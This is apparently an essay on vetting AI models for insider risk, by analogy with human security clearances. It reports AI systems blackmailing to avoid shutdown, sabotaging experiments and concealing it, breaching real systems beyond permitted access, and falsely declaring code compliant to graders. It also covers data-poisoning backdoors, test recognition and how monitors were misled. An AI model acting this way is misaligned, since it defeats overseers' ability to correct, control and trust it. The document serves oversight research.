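Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They start from the US government's definition of insider threat, which includes unwitting harm. Under this definition, an insider needs only authorised access and actions that could damage national security, so it doesn't matter whether a model has intentions. They also point out that many American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programs built on them may not cover models.

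In a preprint, Martin and Mercer doubt that language models have intent in the human sense. They trace much of the danger to the people around a model. A contractor might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, or an insider might turn the model against the organisation. Graves accepts that models do not betray anyone for money or ideology but thinks an agency must still check what a model does with its access.

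"Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked war plan is equally harmful whether an analyst or a model leaked it, but a poor description of how the risk arises and how anyone could detect it. Pistillo and colleagues themselves recommend testing models adversarially in realistic settings, which no agency could do to its staff on the same scale. Their claim that the US government has "successfully" addressed insider threats from people is generous, given that Montes spied for sixteen years, so extending the existing programs to models would not be enough.

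Intent also affects the choice of remedy. If a model leaks a file by mistake, blocking that route may be enough. If it leaks the file in pursuit of a goal, it may look for another route. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these cases by how consistent a model's failures are. A misaligned model keeps producing the same unwanted outcome, whereas an incoherent one fails differently each time. Models often fail in ways that seem random and serve no goal. For those failures, organisations would do better with ordinary reliability tests and limits on access than with a loyalty check.

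### Training data as a biography

Background investigators learn about a person from records and neighbours' memories. Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on applicants applies directly to a model, but they suggest rough equivalents. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The country where a developer built the model is a little like a person's nationality, and the training data are a little like their associates. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep something like criminal records by listing what models had done wrong.

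In principle, a developer can examine a model's background far more thoroughly than an investigator can examine a person's, because it can keep everything the model learned from and a log of everyone who changed it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend auditable records of this kind, along with filters that detect text planted to corrupt a model, though they consider both underdeveloped.

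A complete record of a model's training data, like a complete biography of a person, is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). If a developer trained a model on a billion documents, a reviewer who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

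A trusted country of origin does not offer much protection either, because a hostile state can post text on public websites that any developer may use. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

### Interviews, references and self-report

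A model is in some ways an ideal interview subject. Martin and Mercer point out that it has endless patience, and they think testers with enough resources might evaluate one in a day. Testers can also ask fresh copies the same question in a hundred different wordings, and no copy has access to the others' answers. Unlike Montes after her 1986 interview, a model restarted from the same saved state retains nothing from its previous interview, unless its developer trains it on the transcripts.

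A model's statements about its own loyalty are still weak evidence. Developers train models to be agreeable and helpful, so a model with a bad goal and a model without one may give the same answer. Personality tests do not help much yet, and Martin and Mercer describe the results so far as patchy.

Reference checks partly apply to AI systems. An organisation can ask a model's other customers about it, and if they use the same version for similar work, their experience is more relevant than a former employer's memory of someone in a different job. Martin and Mercer also recommend having models from several vendors check one another's work, much as human colleagues may notice that someone is acting oddly. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the checker is more likely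 to miss the first model's mistakes.

Self-report is likely to work best for a model's mistakes and small acts of disobedience, and worst for the goals that vetters most want to find. Unlike the Germanwings co-pilot, a model has no career or income to lose by disclosing a problem. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly sabotaged an AI experiment by replacing key values with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only in response to direct questions. Testers should always ask, since asking takes little effort. But a model with a settled bad goal would have a reason to lie, because its developer would respond to a confession by retraining it. A model with a planted backdoor may also be unable to describe it.

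### Deterrence and punishment

Some people stay honest partly because they fear prison or disgrace. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, and that nobody agrees on who should answer for it instead. A developer can shut a model down or retrain it, but the prospect can deter only a model whose goals either step would frustrate. Such a model would also have a reason to hide its goals or resist, as Claude did at the fictional firm.

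Some resentful employees become hostile before they leave. In their preprint, Martin and Mercer thought a model was unlikely to do so just because its owner was about to remove it. The journal version omits this claim and cites a test in which a model chose blackmail to avoid being replaced.

Deterrence still works on people who might tamper with a model. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading hostile states and other attackers that attempts to insert or recruit an AI insider will fail and become public. An engineer who poisons training data can also go to prison, so AI developers have good reason to vet their staff in the ordinary way.

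### Periodic re-checks and monitoring

Agencies recheck clearance holders because people can change without anyone noticing. A deployed model usually changes at known times, when its developer updates it or its owner alters its instructions, tools or data, so testers should recheck it after every change instead of every few years. This includes small changes, which are easy to overlook. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying a model's instructions until it behaves differently. Graves would also recheck a model when laboratories discover new ways for models to fail, or when the mission changes. Testers can run identical tests on the old and new versions and compare the results, which they cannot do with a person before and after a life event such as a divorce.

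Monitoring probably carries over best. An organisation can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends, without the harm this would do to employees' privacy and morale. It can also hold an action until a reviewer approves it. Reviewers lose the personal warning signs that insider-threat analysts use, such as debt and drinking, and must judge an agent by its actions. They may also struggle to keep up. In the Trellix survey, detection and response took 15 hours on average, and an agent can do a great deal of damage in that time. Limits on access reduce the damage, but Martin and Mercer warn that an agent might persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its job.

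Graves proposes that each agency appoint an AI counterintelligence officer, who would work for the agency, not the model's supplier. The officer would need a clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to understand model audits. They would ask which AI agents had handled which data, which reports the agents had helped to produce, and whether the agents behaved differently on high-stakes work. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations. If a model turned out to be unreliable, the officer would work out which judgements it had influenced and which ones the agency should reopen, since the company's repairs to the model would not correct intelligence estimates already issued.

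This damage assessment is the best part of the proposal, because an agency would need it however the fault came to light. Detecting the fault would be harder. The FBI needed outside information to find both Robert Hanssen and Montes. If a model secretly served a foreign state, someone in that state's intelligence service might defect and reveal it. But if a model acquired a bad goal by accident during training, it would have no handler and no one could inform on it.

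### Choosing a candidate and shaping one

An employer can only choose among the people who apply, whereas an AI developer builds the model it vets. Testers can put identical copies of a model into two situations that differ in one detail, such as whether a supervisor seems to be watching, and compare their behaviour. They can repeat the test thousands of times to find behaviour that appears only once in a thousand runs. They can also examine a model's internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic method that translates some of this activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that the internal activity of two Claude models reflected suspicion of being tested more often than their output did. Graves argues that an institution that could inspect a model but chose not to would find that choice hard to defend later.

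Agencies turn away applicants who fail vetting, but a developer can also retrain a model that fails until it passes. A pass after retraining is weaker evidence that the model's goals are good, because the training may have removed only the behaviour that the test detected and not the bad goal. Similarly, an agency that coached everyone who failed a polygraph and then retested them would end up with a mixture of honest staff and well-coached liars. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests in reserve and never training a model to pass them.

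There is some evidence that training can change more than surface behaviour. Graves reports that Anthropic had little success training models on examples of correct behaviour, but much more success training them on the reasons behind it. But the evidence for this improvement still comes from how the models behaved in tests.

Developers have more tools than personnel vetters do, but they know less about what to look for. According to Martin and Mercer, human behaviour has been studied for more than a century, but there is no comparable body of knowledge about AI systems.

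### Ten disloyal employees or ten thousand copies

Suppose a ministry employs 10,000 people and 10 of them are disloyal. A second ministry uses 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that training gave the model a bad goal. The expected number of disloyal workers is 10 in both ministries, but the second will have either 10,000 or none, because all the copies share the same goal.

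| | 10,000 employees, 10 disloyal | 10,000 copies, 0.1% chance of a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number disloyal | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is disloyal | 0 | 99.9% |
| Chance that all are disloyal | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance that two picked at random are both disloyal | About 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row shows why a two-person rule, such as the one for nuclear weapons, protects the first ministry but not the second. If one copy has a bad goal, so does the copy checking it. The second ministry also has no loyal colleagues among the copies to report something odd.

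Using copies has a large advantage. If testers find the bad goal in one copy, they have found it in all 10,000, whereas catching one spy leaves nine others at work. The second ministry can also spend its whole vetting budget on the one model, which comes to $10 million if it would have spent $1,000 checking each of 10,000 employees.

Real copies are not quite this uniform, because they get different instructions and read different documents. A shared bad goal may therefore affect behaviour in only some of them. An attacker might also mislead a single copy through a document it reads, which is more like corrupting one employee. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real rate because there is no large population of similar models in which to count the bad ones.

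Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 to show what a shared failure might look like. Chinese operatives poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws to software that looks American. The agent's developer discovers this nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so the government and companies must rewrite years of infrastructure.

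A ministry could reduce this risk by using models from several companies, but by less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. This may be because companies train models on much of the same internet text and in similar ways, although some answers may also have leaked into the training data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that agents also share biases if developers train them with the same reward model, a program that scores their answers. Forecasting errors are different from disloyalty, but poisoned text on a public website could also enter several companies' training data at once.

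### Why repeated tests can add so little

The second ministry might hope to rule out a bad goal by testing the model many times. Suppose a model with a bad goal would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests, independently each time. Such a model's chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If the ministry's model passed them all, the chance that it had a bad goal would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23 million.

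This calculation fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them. It would then pass whether its goal was good or bad, so the ministry would learn nothing from the results and the chance of a bad goal would stay at 1 in 1,000. If the ministry thinks 10 per cent of models with bad goals could pass in this way, then no number of tests of this kind can bring the chance below about 10 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

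Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general version of this point. If two models with different goals would produce the same results in a finite set of tests, the tester cannot tell from those results which model they have. A model that passes may therefore behave differently outside those tests. The proof assumes that a model can detect signals correlated with testing and change its behaviour in response. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only indirectly.

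Tests are still useful. A failed test reveals a real problem, and testers can learn how a model behaves in the situations they try. The difficulty is also not unique to AI, since Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs.

Evidence from different methods is worth more than repeating the same test, provided that the methods do not all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends focusing research on safety techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading methods do. For example, a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, but this would not change a suspicious training record.

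### Is it a mistake to talk about a model's loyalty?

Evidence that current AI agents act in their own interest is still limited but growing. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholars emphatically rejected the idea that AI agents could do this, but that was decades before the recent advances. Looking for loyalty in a language model can still seem like a category mistake, because loyalty is a human attachment. Martin and Mercer mention a well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which emphasises that they work by statistics.

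The objection is a good reason not to attribute feelings to a model, but vetters can look for hidden loyalty without doing so. A satnav that sends drivers past restaurants that pay its maker puts the maker's interests ahead of the drivers', whether or not it cares about anyone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model similarly, as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Testers can look for this by setting up conflicts of interest and seeing whose interests the model serves.

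Martin and Mercer defend cautious comparisons between AI systems and people as a source of hypotheses. They note that biologists learned to avoid describing animals in human terms, but later found that some animals do have complex social relationships and solve problems in new ways. They suggest that a model might become more trustworthy if its instructions describe it as a happy employee who is loyal to its employer. A tester could check this in an afternoon by running the same tasks with and without that description. The comparison becomes harmful when nobody tests it and a vetter mistakes a model's friendly tone for goodwill.

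### Loyal to whom?

Security clearance adjudicators judge allegiance to the United States, though the revocations of 2025 raised the question of whether that meant loyalty to the president. It is even less clear whom an AI model serves, since it might be its developer, its deployer, its user, or the public.

The interests of a deployer and a user can easily conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that offers the public a shopping assistant instructed to favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available. The assistant follows the company's instructions but is disloyal to the user, which is a harm under agency law, the law on people who act on behalf of others. The paper's proposed solution is to train an agent to be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, except when this would break the law. That does not settle who the principal is when a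 company supplies the agent and a customer uses it.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) instead places the duty of loyalty on developers. It argues that they have so much control over AI assistants that they owe users this duty, much as other professionals in positions of trust do, and that they should not let their interest in keeping people engaged override users' welfare. This avoids the question of whether a model can be loyal, because the duty falls on people.

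Complete loyalty to users would be dangerous too, since some of them want help with crimes. Loyalty to the public can look like betrayal to a deployer. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing among the model behaviours that could create insider risk. If a model reported its deployer's fraud to the police, the deployer would call it a leaker, while the victims would probably be grateful. Vetters therefore have to decide whom a model should serve, and in what order of priority, before they can say whether it has a bad goal.

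Developers can publish that order, and outsiders can then debate it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* suggests that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle openly documented loyalties, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. The hidden beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. In one case, a widely available model regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

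A developer's own checks offer little protection if the person a model is secretly loyal to works there. The FBI had a similar weakness when Earl Pitts, who had spied for Moscow, worked in personnel security. A government that buys a model therefore needs some testers who do not answer to the company that made it.

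## Can researchers find a hidden goal in an AI model?

An alignment audit is an investigation of what goals an AI model has, including any it does not show. Researchers have mostly practised on models in which colleagues had planted a bad goal, and they have often found it. They have done worse with faults that nobody planted. In 2026, Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how recklessly one of its models could behave. Anthropic found out by searching old test records, after the model had got into a real company's database.

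### Staged temptations

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models, including its own and those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to VentureBeat, the researchers put each model in a simulated company where it could read the staff's email and act without asking anyone. The tests included the one in which Claude threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down, and the researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail Kyle, the man responsible for the shutdown. The highest rate was 96 per cent, Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

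Nobody had trained these models to blackmail people, though the researchers had designed the tests to tempt them. Salib (2025) wrote in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that worries about "rogue AI" had until then belonged mostly to science fiction. The tests are good evidence that a model can choose to harm the people it works for without being told to, but poor evidence of how often this happens in real offices, where a threat, a secret and an unsupervised email account seldom come together. Similarly, a sting operation can show that an official will sell secrets when asked, but not how often anyone asks.

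It is also unclear whether the models had a goal at all. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour of Anthropic's models to a gap in their training. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When Claude was given an inbox and faced a threat, it apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail came from a role the scenario evoked, and an auditor looking for a settled secret aim like Ana Montes's would not have found one.

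### Training the blackmail away

Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It achieved this by training the model on invented scenarios that closely resembled the test. In situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so its low score overstated how much its behavior had improved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

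They compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also explains its values | 29 million | 3% |
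| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model never practised anything like the test. Its improvement on the test therefore probably reflects a deeper change, and the model also did best on a broad automated audit.

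New scenarios still expose misbehavior in models. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through the staged AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced key values with zeros. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an action once, and the other ten models never hid anything in 200 runs. But several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

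Nobody had planted this behaviour either, but the scenario gave the model a history of objecting to the experiment. The researchers had also refined the scenario by trying versions on a few models, including Gemini. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has found a scenario that triggers the behaviour in it.

Behaviour also varied between runs of the same model. In another scenario, a fictional founder wanted to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, helped him in one run and refused to send a misleading notice in another. In a third, it helped at first, then passed the evidence to a lawyer without his permission. A tester who ran the scenario once could have reached any of three very different verdicts.

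### Finding a goal that researchers planted

When an auditor finds no hidden goal in a model, either there was none or the audit missed it. Researchers can tell which by planting a goal themselves, because they then know the right answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage procedure they used.

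The researchers first added invented documents to the model's training data. These described a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, which developers use to score answers. According to the fake study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, and others are harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model's hidden goal was to please its scorer, even at the user's expense.

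Anthropic gave the puzzle to teams of human researchers, and later to AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it did not know about the published puzzle. The agent could question the model and, in some versions of the test, search its training data or inspect its internal activity. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of the scorers' biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice that the model put chocolate in everything.

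Access to training data helped a lot, but agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fake Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected a bad goal to come from. The FBI made a similar mistake when it looked for Robert Hanssen at the CIA. Agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

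There would probably be no paper describing a goal that arose by accident, so an auditor would have to work it out from scattered examples. Success at this puzzle is therefore weaker evidence that auditors can find unplanted goals than it first appears.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran it on two harmless models and three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But five models is a very small sample. An audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would clear two in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers had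 also not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the test was more like catching Jack Teixeira than catching Montes.

AuditBench, a larger benchmark that Anthropic released for comparing auditing tools, has 56 models with planted behaviours that the models hide. An AI investigator did best with tools that only question a model from outside, though tools for looking inside it sometimes helped.

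The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Adversarial training, which prepares a model to withstand an auditor's attempts to expose it, made auditing harder still. An engineer planting a secret loyalty could choose the method that is hardest to detect, so an average success rate across all 56 models would probably overstate the chance of detecting a deliberate attack.

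### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test can pass it whatever its goals are. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Vetters assume it in people, since anyone taking a polygraph knows they are being tested. Testers of AI models hoped to do better by disguising tests as ordinary work.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial. In the staged AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other companies did so in at most 2 of 20. Gemini did not behave better in the runs where it wrote this. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model that treats a situation as artificial may also misbehave more readily, so awareness can make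 test results look better or worse than the model's real conduct.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers could ask whether it thinks it is being tested, but the question may prompt it to piece together clues it had not noticed, and a deceptive model could lie.

In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But when Anthropic's researchers translated its internal activity into text, one passage read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model may have refused because it would never blackmail anyone or because it recognised the scenario as a test, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

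### Turning internal activity into text

While a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The list holds information about what the model is doing, but a person cannot read it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the list into a few short paragraphs of English. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check such a description directly. Anthropic explains that it gets round this by training a second copy of the model to work backwards. The training goes as follows:

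1. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
3. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the higher the reward for the copy that wrote the description. Both copies improve together.

Researchers measure success by comparing the rebuilt activations with a crude guess:

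score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they still lose a good deal of information.

Two copies rewarded in this way might invent a private code, writing text that reads like English but carries its information in, say, the order of the paragraphs. To check, the researchers reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

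The researchers also tested whether the descriptions corresponded to anything that affected the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the NLA's description indicated that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and adjusted the model's activity accordingly. This worked about half the time, with the model ending the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

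A more useful check came from an accidental fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's output suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

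NLA descriptions also contain made-up claims. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could verify only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to an auditor.

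To measure unstated awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the NLA's 50 descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic the figure was 4 per cent (2 of 50), and both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critique of the method, cites rates of 26 per cent for a well-known set of coding problems and under 1 per cent for real user traffic.

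Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its beliefs. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. When they adjusted the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of a test, measured awareness moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but 26 per cent is still not a reliable count, because sampling 50 tokens is an arbitrary choice and can miss the important ones. In the blackmail test, the NLA indicated awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it.

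Agents that could use an NLA also sometimes found the planted Oxford goal without any access to training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The result depended on which stage of the model's processing the NLA read. An NLA that read activations from a later stage revealed individual quirks but not the hidden aim behind them.

Some evidence suggests that the method can also reveal deception that researchers did not plant. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The NLA indicated that the model was reasoning about whoever would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead them, though none of this reasoning appeared in what it wrote.

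Reading a single token's activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so auditors cannot routinely read a whole long session. A longer-term worry in the critique is that developers might reward models whose translated activity looks innocent. Models could then learn to produce innocent-looking activity, and the method would lose its value, as a polygraph does against people who have practised with one.

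### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three in a scan of about 141,000 test records and the fourth in records that the scan had missed. A search of about 481 million records turned up no others as serious. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

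Claude Mythos 5 caused the worst breach. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation.

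In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation and treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

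The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, and changed what it saw. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it went ahead just as often, in about 45 per cent of replays. It abandoned that route only when they showed it a line of text stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for another way to upload the package.

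A reminder about which systems were off limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Most of this behaviour looks like the model getting caught up in its task. Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide evidence, so an auditor searching for a secret loyalty would have been looking for the wrong problem.

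The evidence on candour is less clear. When answering follow-up questions, Mythos 5 admitted 13 per cent of the time that it might be causing real harm, but 27 per cent of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note. In 44 of 234 actions where its reasoning described the environment as simulated, an NLA's output described the environment as real. Anthropic regards these results as weak because NLA output can contain made-up claims. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, but it has given METR, an outside evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation.

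The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed the incident with an explicit note that access was prohibited, it left the company alone. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time.

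### Why the audits missed it

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed realistic and artificial signals and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, along with other tasks that a model can complete only by probing the limits of its test environment. Nobody planted a goal in any of the models below.

| Model | Seriously harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to break out of the test environment |
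|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out, yet it did something seriously harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 had the worst result on one test and a better than average result on the other. An auditor running only one of the tests could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

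The percentages are less reliable. The AI agent running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the remaining misbehaviour would occur in real use.

Monitoring a model while it works can catch what an audit misses, but Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of the monitors too. When Anthropic ran the model's records through a monitor that reviews completed sessions, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An investigator who relied on Aldrich Ames's explanation of his wealth would have made much the same mistake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this sort of behaviour reliably.

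Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other because staff found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out this practice probably made the model more reckless. Removing flawed exercises that reward cheating may also help. Screening the training data for harmful content is not enough, because research published in October 2026 showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.
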